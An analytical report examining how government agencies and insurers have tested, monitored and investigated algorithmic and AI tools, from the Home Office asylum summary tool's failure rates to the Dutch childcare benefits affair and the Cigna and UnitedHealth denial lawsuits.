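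Staff get one-sided feedback in ordinary work, which makes it harder to learn when to trust a tool. A judge may hear that someone she released has committed a crime, but she never hears that someone she detained would have been harmless. Similarly, a child-protection team usually hears again about a family it left alone only if somebody makes another report. Angelova and colleagues found that this kind of news can make decisions worse. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other people who were clearly low-risk, and misconduct among those they released did not detectably fall.

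## Monitoring data from tools in government use

After a trial ends, a department can keep checking a tool's output for as long as it uses the tool. These checks cover ordinary staff and ordinary cases, including awkward ones that a trial might leave out. However, they usually lack a comparison group, and the department decides what to count and publish. For example, specialists checked summaries from the Home Office's asylum summary tool in a 2024 pilot and again after all asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. They rejected 9% in the pilot and 22% in the first stage of the later checks.

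### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried the tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In the first eight weeks, 60 decision-makers worked with summaries and 15 without. In a second eight-week phase, 45 worked with summaries and 15 without. Staff logged 334 cases in the group with the tool and 95 in the comparison group.

Decision-makers with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less per case reviewing interview transcripts, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. They reported their own times and knew the tool was supposed to save time, so the true saving could be smaller. The figure also excludes the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before a decision-maker could use it. Comparing a summary with a 50-page transcript could easily take more than 23 minutes, so the pilot may well have taken more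 Home Office staff time than it saved.

The specialists rejected 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and decision-makers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office doesn't say how many summaries the tool produced. If the number was close to the 334 logged cases, the specialists rejected about 30, and the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate is about 6% to 12%.

Assessors later graded a dip sample of decisions from both groups. They upheld a similar proportion in each, and none of the faults they recorded had to do with the tool. But the Home Office doesn't give the size of the sample, and a small one could hide a substantial difference. Suppose the assessors had graded every logged case and upheld 90% in each group. The margin of error on the difference would still be

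$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{334} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{95}} \approx 6.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

With 50 decisions from each group, it would be about 12 points. The report's summary reasonably says that the tool "did not appear" to affect decision quality, but the conclusion says that it had no effect, which the pilot was too small to establish.

Users were fairly positive. Of the 26 who answered a survey after the first phase, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Some users (23%, presumably six people) were not fully confident in the content of the summaries, even though specialists had already approved them. Only six people answered the survey after the second phase, and the Home Office left their answers out.

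The Home Office interviewed 11 staff to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None thought that a summary had influenced, or could influence, their decisions. That is weak reassurance, because people often don't notice such influence. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, even participants who rated the tool's recommendations as poor changed their choices because of them. The Home Office could have learned more by giving staff closed cases with faulty summaries and counting how many of the faults appeared in their decisions.

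### Losing the check before use

The pilot compared decision-makers who had no summary with decision-makers whose summaries a specialist had approved. Caseworkers now seem to get summaries that nobody has checked. In April 2026, an MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching them. Norris, the minister who replied, cited the caseworker as the human in the loop and the routine quality checks of interviews and decisions, but did not mention any check of the summaries before use. Norris added that the Home Office was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback. After a six-month investigation, Open Rights Group concluded that the generated summaries have no quality assurance, though it also reports that experts checked a small sample. The group presumably means that nobody checks each summary before a caseworker reads it.

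Suppose the tool writes 1,000 summaries, 90 of them are faulty, and specialists find and remove 80 of those. Decision-makers then receive 920 summaries, 10 of them faulty. If they catch half of the faulty ones, they miss five. Without the specialists, equally careful decision-makers would receive all 90 faulty summaries and miss 45, nine times as many.

Caseworkers in the pilot saw so few faults that a dip sample of their decisions could look fine whether they were good or bad at spotting them. The assessors also could not have learned how caseworkers would handle the worst summaries, because the specialists had removed them.

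Removing those summaries may also have left the group using the tool with slightly easier cases than the comparison group. The tool probably fails more often on long or confused transcripts, and the Home Office may have left similar transcripts in the comparison group. With only 9% of summaries removed, this is unlikely to explain the whole time saving, but it could explain part of it.

The pilot report recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages, and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards. But a week before the rollout, Norris answered an MP's question about error rates by citing only the pilot's figures.

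### The checks after the rollout

The Electronic Immigration Network's news report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the later figures. Open Rights Group's investigation drew on letters and answers from ministers and on replies to freedom of information requests. Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked 203 summaries, and about 45 (22%) failed an initial assessment. The experts examined 56 summaries at a second stage, and 30 failed.

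| | 2024 pilot | Checks from April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Technical specialists | Subject-matter experts |
| Summaries checked | All of them | 203 |
| Reported failures | 9% | 22% at the first stage; 30 of 56 at the second |
| Reason for failing a summary | Inaccurate or missing information | Unclear |
| What happened to a failed summary | The case went ahead without it | Not reported |

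If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the failure rate at the first stage has a 95% confidence interval of

$$0.222 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.222 \times 0.778}{203}} = 0.222 \pm 0.057$$

or roughly 16% to 28%. That is well above the pilot's 9%, even allowing for the uncertainty in the pilot figure, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

A change in how reviewers marked the summaries could explain it. The specialists in the pilot removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information, but every summary leaves out most of the interview, so they must have judged which omissions mattered. The later experts may have been stricter. They may also have known more about asylum law and recognised the importance of facts that the technical specialists had overlooked, in which case the pilot's 9% was too low.

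The cases may also have differed. The pilot covered two units, whereas the live tool covers the whole country and probably handles a wider range of languages, interviewers and types of claim. The Home Office could separate these explanations without much work by having the same experts mark a mixture of pilot and live summaries, without telling them which were which.

How the experts chose the 203 summaries matters at least as much as how they marked them. The 22% estimate is too high for the tool as a whole if they looked mainly at summaries that caseworkers had complained about, and too low if they chose short, simple cases to save time. The confidence interval doesn't account for either possibility, because it covers only random sampling error.

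The second stage is harder to interpret because the reported figures could mean several things. Open Rights Group reports the results as 22% and 15% of the sample, and 30 failures out of 203 does come to 15%.

The experts may have used the second stage to recheck doubtful summaries, replacing the first verdict with the second. The final failure rate would then be 15%, and the difference from the pilot's 9% would be close to what chance could produce. But they can't have rechecked only the failures, because there were about 45 failures and the second stage covered 56 summaries.

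Alternatively, the second stage may have been a harder test for summaries that had passed the first. In that case, about 75 of the 203 summaries failed, or 37%. Another 102 or so passed the first stage but were not tested in the second. If they would have failed at the same rate as the 56 that were, about 64% of the whole sample was unfit for use. The published numbers are therefore compatible with a failure rate of either 15% or about 64%.

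### Is 0.3% too few?

The figure that has attracted the most attention, 0.3%, comes from dividing 203 by an estimated 70,000 cases that the Home Office processed between April and July. That estimate looks high because the tool became operational only on 27 April, and a total of 62,171 cases were awaiting a first decision at the end of September 2025, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the group commissioned. If the tool had summarised 20,000 interviews, the experts would have checked about 1% of them.

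The total number of summaries hardly matters for estimating the overall failure rate, because a random sample of 203 gives about the same margin of error whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. The total does matter for estimating how many people faulty summaries might affect. At a failure rate of 22%, about 4,400 summaries would be faulty if the total were 20,000, and about 15,400 if it were 70,000.

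The sample is too small to show much about particular groups. If one applicant in 20 spoke a rare dialect, about ten of the 203 summaries would come from such interviews. If two of those ten failed, the group's failure rate in the sample would be 20%, close to the overall rate, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The experts could check the tool for bias against small groups by deliberately sampling more summaries from them. With 200 summaries from rare-dialect interviews and 200 from the rest, they could estimate the difference in failure rates to within about 8 percentage points.

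The sample of 203 checks is also too small to track changes from month to month. If the experts spread the checks over about three months, they did fewer than 70 a month, which gives each monthly failure rate a margin of error of about 10 points. If the rate rose from 22% to 30% after a software update, no one could tell the increase from an unlucky sample.

The Home Office's other source of information is staff feedback. It set up an inbox where staff can report mistakes made by the summary tool's sister tool, which searches the department's notes on conditions in other countries. Norris said it would take the same approach with the summary tool. An inbox costs little and could quickly reveal a common fault, but it receives only the mistakes that staff notice and choose to report. Ten reports in a month could reflect ten mistakes, or a thousand that caseworkers mostly missed or ignored.

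The search tool has less evidence behind it than the summary tool. In its pilot, two of the 39 survey respondents (5%) were not confident that it was accurate. The survey measured confidence, and users can be confident in a wrong answer. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing the search tool. EIN reports that by August another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped.

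No published figure shows whether the summaries have sped up decisions since the rollout. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. These figures are evidence against the claim that the tool has already made the system faster, but they don't show that it slowed decisions, because staff numbers, new rules and the kinds of claims people make also affect how long decisions take.

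### Whether caseworkers read the whole transcript

The Home Office's main answer to worries about accuracy is that the summary is only an aid. Caseworkers can't use the tool to decide a claim, and they must read all the evidence before deciding. If they read it carefully, a wrong year in a summary needn't do any harm.

In the legal opinion, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson dispute how well this works, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. They accept that the law doesn't allow the tool to replace any part of the decision, but doubt that this holds in practice. They argue that a summary saves time by letting people skip material, so a caseworker who had to read every page to check it would save very little. They suspect that caseworkers under pressure will rely on the summary.

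The pilot's time figures don't settle this. A 50-page transcript with 250 words per page has 12,500 words and would take about 50 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, close to the 49 minutes that decision-makers with summaries reported. They could have read the transcript once and used the summary instead of rereading it, while the comparison group spent longer finding its way around the transcript. Some users did describe the summary as a refresher. But the average could also be 49 minutes if some caseworkers read everything twice and others skimmed. The Home Office could find out more from records of how long caseworkers keep each transcript open, although they may not be reading it all that time.

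The opinion has stronger evidence about what a careful reader would need. Some users of the pilot version complained that it saved them little time because it gave no references to the transcript. The opinion also cites research showing that language models can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and too little to the middle. In the invented case of the woman who corrects the year of her arrest, the correction comes on page 41 of 58, where a model might miss it.

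The lawyers also say that an asylum decision must take account of everything material, including details that seem minor on their own. They argue that if a caseworker relied on a summary that left out something important, the decision could be unlawful because it ignored relevant evidence or rested on a mistake of fact. They also think fairness entitles applicants to know about the tool and see the summary. The opinion is not a court ruling, and Open Rights Group, which paid for it, campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions. But the argument about relevant evidence doesn't depend on how often the tool fails, since even one unlawful refusal could send someone back to persecution.

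At the time of writing, the lawyers could find no clear guidance telling decision-makers to read all the source material. Norris's statement that caseworkers are required to do so partly answers that complaint, but it doesn't cover how the Home Office would notice if somebody didn't. One question in the Home Office's quality checks is whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. A caseworker could pass by mentioning each document, and the question doesn't cover whether the summary agreed with the interview.

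Neither the pilot nor the later checks compared the tool's accuracy with that of caseworkers working without it. Caseworkers who read a long transcript without a summary also forget things and write down wrong dates. A tool that fails 22% of the time may be only slightly worse than caseworkers if they get an important fact wrong in 15% of cases, but it is much worse if they do so in 2%. The opinion criticises the Home Office for not publishing the level of accuracy it considers good enough. That criticism seems right, and the department would first have to measure its own staff's error rate to set a sensible level.

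Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) rules on disputes over freedom of information requests in the UK. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO ruled that the Home Office could refuse a request for information about how the department had evaluated its pilots of asylum AI tools, because the information related to the making of government policy and some of it had been given in confidence. The ruling doesn't cover whether the tools work. According to Open Rights Group, the department has also refused to disclose the prompts, the model's instructions for what to put in a summary. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model left out a fact by mistake or because it was instructed to.

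### Declassifying old cables

The US State Department gave an AI tool a task that is easier to check. When classified cables (messages between embassies and Washington) reach 25 years old, department staff review them and decide which to make public. In a pilot from October 2022 to January 2023, the department trained a model on its reviewers' 2020 and 2021 decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then ran it on cables from 1997.

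The model scored each cable by how likely a reviewer was to release it. Where the score was clearly high or low, the department could use the model's answer. Reviewers read the uncertain cables and continued to do quality checks. The department reported that the model agreed with human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time and could save more than 60% of the staff time.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiments supported this division of work. Success is also easier to measure here than with summaries, because a cable is either released or withheld, and anyone with both sets of decisions can count how often they match. Two good summaries of the same interview might have almost no sentences in common.

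A high rate of agreement can be misleading if nearly all the cables get the same answer. Suppose reviewers would release 960 of 1,000 cables and withhold 40. A program that released everything would agree with them 96% of the time, but it would release all 40 that they would withhold. A model that agreed 98% of the time would still differ from the reviewers on 20 cables. Withholding all 20 by mistake would make some historians wait longer, while releasing all 20 by mistake would publish half of the cables that reviewers wanted to protect.

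The department would therefore need to report two figures, the share of releasable cables that the model withheld and the share of sensitive cables that it released. The second matters more because nobody can take back a secret after publication, as the release of people's personal details in the Kennedy files showed. Reviewers could estimate the second figure by reading a sample of the cables the model was confident about releasing. If only a few in a thousand of those are sensitive, they would have to read thousands to get a useful estimate.

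A model can also agree with past reviewers and still be wrong. Like a hiring tool that learns from managers' past choices, a model that copied reviewers' excessive caution about some country would still do well in a test against similar reviewers. The model could also misjudge new subjects. If a crisis began in 1997, cables from the two previous years would give the model no decisions about it to learn from. It might still give cables about the crisis a confident score because they resembled harmless ones in other ways. It would be sensible to check extra cables on subjects that are new that year.

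### Choosing which benefit claims to investigate

Monitoring a ranking tool is harder because a department usually learns the truth only about the cases it investigates. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. An advance is a loan to cover the wait for the first payment. Staff investigate the claims the model selects and make the decision themselves.

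The department analysed the model's fairness in February 2024 and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity". The model wrongly selected people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said this raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person always makes the final decision. When it released the analysis under freedom of information law, it blacked out which ages and nationalities fared worse. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion.

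Human review can prevent some of the harm. If an investigator finds that a claim is honest, the claimant gets the money. But by then the investigation may have delayed a loan that the claimant needed for food or rent. As with child protection, human review also doesn't cover the cases that the model didn't select.

A common test compares how often investigators find fraud among the selected claims from each group, but these rates can differ even when the model applies the same cut-off to every group. Suppose the model selects every claim with at least a 20% chance of fraud. In one group, all the selected claims have a 25% chance. In another, half have a 25% chance and half have a 65% chance. Investigators will find fraud in 25% of the first group's selected claims and 45% of the second's, so a larger share of the people selected in the first group are honest.

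The 2024 finding is therefore a good reason to investigate the model, but how serious the disparity is depends on its size and cause, and the department did not publish enough to judge either. The department could reveal more by also investigating a random sample of claims, without telling investigators which claims the model selected. This would show how much fraud the model misses in each group and whether investigators treat a claim more harshly when they think a computer flagged it.

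The department's reason for the redactions was that fraudsters might use the details to avoid detection. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the model's inputs secret, but a much weaker one for withholding error rates, because people can't easily change their age or nationality to look honest.

### Prioritising immigration cases

The Home Office's ranking tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), suggests which people's cases officials should deal with and what they should do next. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a study for Open Rights Group, calls the tool opaque. When asked for its business rules, the Home Office released some of them with redactions, and the ICO accepted that publishing the rest could harm the operation of immigration controls.

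Training documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that officials have to explain in writing why they reject one of the tool's suggestions, but can accept one with a click. Users of the benefits tool Avola may be in a similar position. If the Home Office published the share of suggestions that officials accept, the extra work of rejecting one would make the figure very hard to interpret. An acceptance rate of 95% could mean that the suggestions were nearly always good, or that officials were avoiding the paperwork.

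A short experiment could help tell these apart. In a random half of cases, the Home Office could ask officials for a brief reason whether they accept or reject the suggestion. If rejections rose from 5% to 12%, the extra work of rejecting had been putting officials off. A second official would then have to review the additional rejections without seeing the tool's suggestion, since some might be mistakes.

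Even a well-run experiment of this kind would cover only the suggestions that officials see. If IPIC gives a person's case a low priority, they might wait months longer for a decision without any official having accepted or rejected anything. To monitor this, the department would have to compare waiting times between groups and review some low-priority cases by hand. It could publish the results without disclosing any rules.

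Some review tools have no published error rate. AI now summarises barring referrals, for example, which employers send when they believe someone may be unsafe to work with children or vulnerable adults. A summary that omits an allegation could help a dangerous person stay in work, while one that presents a suspicion as a finding could end an innocent person's career. The two errors would need to be counted separately, because a single accuracy rate would not show which was more common.

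## Investigations of failures

When a department publishes no error rates, outsiders often learn about a tool's mistakes only after people have been harmed. Regulators, courts and journalists then investigate, sometimes using internal records that a trial or monitoring report would leave out. They have to establish what the tool did, who was supposed to check it and what those people could see before they can judge whether the tool, the supervision or the policy was at fault. Even with those facts, the parties often disagree about which was at fault.

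### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government helps about 583,000 households with the cost of childcare. Toeslagen, the benefits office of the tax administration, pays in advance and checks later, which leaves the system open to abuse. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on detecting fraud, especially after a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authorities then falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Some had to repay thousands of euros.

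The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated how the office had used nationality. Its 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes the risk classification model, a ranking tool that the office had used since 2013. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Staff seem to have checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, but the office told the national ombudsman that they checked essentially everything above 0.8 and then the next highest scores.

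One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority could confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax administration said the model had used it since 2013, but nobody had documented the earlier versions. According to the office's director, being foreign raised the score but could not make it high without other indicators.

News reports sometimes describe this differently. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) says that a second nationality affected people's chances of getting an allowance. But the authority found that the model counted Dutch people with a second passport as Dutch. The tax office broke the law by keeping records of their second nationality, but the model didn't use those records.

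Nationality was also a poor proxy for lawful residence in the Netherlands, which foreign parents need to qualify for the benefit. The model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it raised the scores even of foreign parents who met this requirement. The authority concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information, and that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

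### What the benefits staff could see

The caseworker who checked a selected application could read what the parent had entered, contact the parent and look up the parent's nationality, but she could not see which indicators had raised the score. The tax administration said that the caseworker "does not know why the system selects a case". She could therefore see that an applicant was foreign without knowing that this had contributed to the application's selection.

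Hiding a tool's reasons from a checker can be good practice because it makes her form her own view, but it works only if she doesn't know which files the tool flagged. The benefits staff knew that the system had selected the file, so they had a reason to be suspicious but no way to judge whether it was a good one. Mixing in some randomly chosen applications, as with the DWP's fraud model, would have kept staff from knowing which files the system had flagged.

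A caseworker who cleared a parent could not undo all the harm of being selected. Selection could delay the payment, and the office usually asked the parent for documents as well. Amnesty International reports that when parents asked what was wrong or missing, the tax authorities often didn't answer and consistently refused to explain their decisions.

The authority received tip-offs about nationality in April and July 2017. The tax administration replied in July that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. In April 2019, the benefits office's director conceded that this reply was wrong or incomplete. According to Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019), two Dutch newsrooms reported the authority's investigation in May 2019 and members of parliament demanded answers.

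By then the model had already stopped using nationality as an indicator. The tax administration said that the indicator dropped out when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. At that time, the administration was still officially denying that it had ever used nationality.

### The tool's share of the blame

The model was probably not the main cause of the false accusations. If it selected 100 applications a month, it selected about 8,400 from 2013 to the end of 2019. Even if all of them had led to false accusations, that would be well short of tens of thousands. The total could be higher if staff did check every application that scored above 0.8, but the office also had other ways of finding suspects.

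People ran some of those searches themselves. In July 2013, the office ordered a monthly list of applicants' nationalities so that staff could look for a sudden rise in claims from one group. In two investigations, staff requested data on all applicants of a particular nationality after a report of fraud. The authority found these practices discriminatory too. It could not establish how often staff had run the monthly search, because an employee, citing data protection rules, had deleted the searches.

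The policy was also harsh regardless of how the office had chosen the family. The national ombudsman called the office's approach disproportionate in 2017, and an official advisory committee later concluded that the office had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. A parliamentary report found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair.

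The tool, the supervision and the policy were therefore all at fault. A fair model would have sent fewer foreign parents to the manual check, but the parents it selected would still have been refused an explanation, and the fraud team would still have searched by nationality.

The junior minister responsible told parliament that she accepted the authority's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It imposed another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). More recently, the dispute has been about other tools. In the opinion piece *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service*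 (2025), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom says that the authority found half of the tax administration's algorithms to be poorly justified and discriminatory. The administration considers that reading exaggerated, since the authority only questioned in its letter whether the algorithms comply with the law.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The main dispute in the US health insurance cases is whether doctors really made the decisions that bear their names. Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one Cigna's policies accept for the procedure. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and PxDx does appear to be much simpler than a language model or a trained risk score. But the supervision problem is the same, because the system picks out claims to deny and a doctor has to sign off the denial.

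Patients who sued Cigna in California say that its doctors signed denials in batches without evaluating each claim. Cigna replies in the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its PxDx tool speeds up approvals and sends mismatched claims to its medical directors, who can approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, relevant policy and other basic claim information.

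The best-known figure comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which broke the story in March 2023. As InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* recounts, ProPublica reported from documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to

$$300{,}000 \times 1.2 \text{ seconds} = 100 \text{ hours}$$

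of doctors' time. Spending one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours. Cigna calls the figure inaccurate and says that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, will prove it. It offered no other figure in the joint report.

Nobody could plausibly read a procedure, a diagnosis and a policy in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were approving the system's output without reading it. The denials could still have been correct. Cigna points out that ProPublica's own article described PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims that the company had a right to deny. If a policy covers a test for only five diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a computer can detect the mismatch without a doctor.

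A doctor would be useful where the claim form was wrong or incomplete, for instance if the clinic had left out one of the five accepted diagnoses. But she could not discover this from the items that Cigna lists, however long she studied them. She would need the medical notes or a call to the clinic. In practice, this leaves the patient to find the mistake. Cigna says that its denial letters give the reason and explain how to appeal, and that its medical directors can and would reverse a denial if they received the missing information.

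In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the lawsuit go ahead. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) addresses only whether the patients had a legal case to argue, not what Cigna's doctors did. Courthouse News reports that Drozd dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the treatment, but allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to members. He wrote that treating a decision as a doctor's because a medical director "pushes the button" would conflict with the plan's plain language.

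By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October to file for *class certification*, which would allow them to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Cigna's reply would be due in January 2027. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

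### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The company's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for members of Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance scheme for older people. The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), an overview by a critic of the insurance industry.

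The lawsuit's lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he had the fractures and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies the central allegation that it used nH Predict in place of doctors.

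UnitedHealth Group gives its own account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve care but not deny it. When they can't tell whether the insurance covers a longer stay, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who decides from the patient's records without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for the patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next coverage review, but they have the final say on the schedule.

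Even if all of this is true, the tool can affect who loses coverage, because each review is a chance for the insurer to stop paying. Suppose doctors wrongly end coverage in 5% of the reviews of patients who still need care, and these mistakes are independent of each other. A patient with two reviews during a stay would have about a 10% chance of wrongly losing coverage, and a patient with four would have about a 19% chance. If the tool predicts a short stay, the patient would probably be reviewed sooner and more times. Doctors who made every decision independently of the tool would still have no way to correct this.

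Staff targets would give the tool's prediction more weight. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news site STAT that managers wanted coordinators to keep stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, or about five hours for a projected 20-day stay. If managers applied the target to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If they applied it to a coordinator's average, she could give one patient an extra week only by shortening other patients' stays. She could not deny care herself, but she could refer more cases to the doctors who could. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

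### The 90% error rate

The 90% error rate often cited for nH Predict comes, according to Potter, from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is likely too high for denials as a whole. UnitedHealth also disputes that the tool made any denials, so the figure may not measure the tool's errors at all.

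Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers are more informative because more people appealed. Potter reports that these insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The insurers therefore reversed more than 300,000 denials, or nearly 10% of the total. Some reversals will have followed new information rather than a mistake, and the figures include decisions made without AI.

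The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the patients' case, but naviHealth took over managing these claims in the same month the tool came into use, so new staff, rules or targets could also explain the increase.

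The lawsuit may never establish whether the denials were medically right. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining case is mainly about whether UnitedHealth broke its contract, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The March 2026 order requires the company to disclose how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, what incentives staff had, and how an internal AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code. The patients' lawyers may therefore learn a lot about how people used the predictions, but they will find it hard to test the predictions' accuracy.

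As of late 2026, no court had decided whether the tool denied anyone care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December to ask for class certification and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Those dates may move later, because in September the court gave the patients' experts another month and told both sides to propose other extensions. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case set a deadline of 15 October for the patients' expert reports on class certification.

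### A résumé screen, the Kennedy files and an unauthorised tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) caught a mistake much sooner, but only after it had affected recruits' training. In 2025 the agency was trying to hire 10,000 officers quickly and used an AI tool to scan their résumés. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026), which summarises news reports, the tool wrongly classified some recruits as having worked in law enforcement. ICE gave them a shortened training course, and some reached field offices without proper training. The agency then found the error, reviewed the résumés by hand and sent the affected recruits for more training. This seems to have happened in autumn 2025, and the press reported it in January 2026.

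This task had a right answer, usually stated in the résumé, unlike the experiments in which tools ranked equally good candidates. Recruits, and anyone who read their résumés, could tell whether they had been police officers. The tool made the mistake, but the agency let an unchecked classification determine how much training an armed officer received. Manually checking everyone bound for the short course would have cost little compared with retraining them.

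It isn't clear that AI made a mistake in the Kennedy case. In March 2025 the US government released more than 1,100 files on President John F. Kennedy's assassination. Some contained the Social Security numbers and birth dates of living people, including former congressional staff. Baio reports in *Tulsi Gabbard says she used AI to decide which JFK assassination files* that Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, later credited AI with speeding up the release of files on the Kennedy assassinations, which had previously required people to look at every page. She said the tools could look for material that was sensitive for living relatives.

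Neither Baio's report nor other accounts of the release establish whether the AI missed the Social Security numbers. The software may have missed them, it may have flagged them and someone released them anyway, or nobody may have used it on those pages. Lauren Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, points out that the National Archives, which coordinated the release, could already redact Social Security numbers automatically. These numbers have a fixed format, so a simple program can find most of them. Officials may therefore have failed to use a tool they already had. After the Washington Post reported the disclosure, the White House offered the people affected new numbers and free credit monitoring.

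A public servant in New South Wales, Australia, used an unauthorised AI tool to compile reports for the state's Housing Development Authority. After a newspaper reported this, reviewers examined 72 of the reports and found no errors. iTnews' *NSW Housing Development Authority largely cleared on shadow AI use* says the reviewers rated the risk to planning decisions as low and urged the authority to check the remaining reports, which the opposition said could number in the hundreds.

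If the 72 were a random sample, the true share of reports with errors is probably below about 4%, at 95% confidence. Up to about a dozen of the remaining 300 reports could therefore still be faulty. The review also expressed confidence that the authority's other checks would have caught any errors. The 72 reports can't support that, since they contained no errors to catch.

### Why some errors lasted for years

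The New South Wales check found no problems, and such results rarely become news. This one did only because a newspaper had already reported on the unauthorised tool. When a reviewer corrects a bad summary, normally nobody outside the office hears about it. A collection of case reports will therefore make supervision look worse than it is.

They are better evidence about how a failure continues once it has started. Here the cases differ a good deal.

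| Case | Who had the information to recognise a mistake | What exposed the problem | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials who could see the model's indicators | Tip-offs to the data protection authority | Three years from the first tip-off to published findings |
| Cigna | Patients and their doctors | ProPublica's reporting | Courts still undecided more than three years later |
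| UnitedHealth | Patients, families and nursing staff | STAT's reporting and a lawsuit | Courts still undecided seven years after the tool came into use |
| ICE recruits | Recruits and anyone who read the résumés | The agency's own discovery | Apparently a few months at most |
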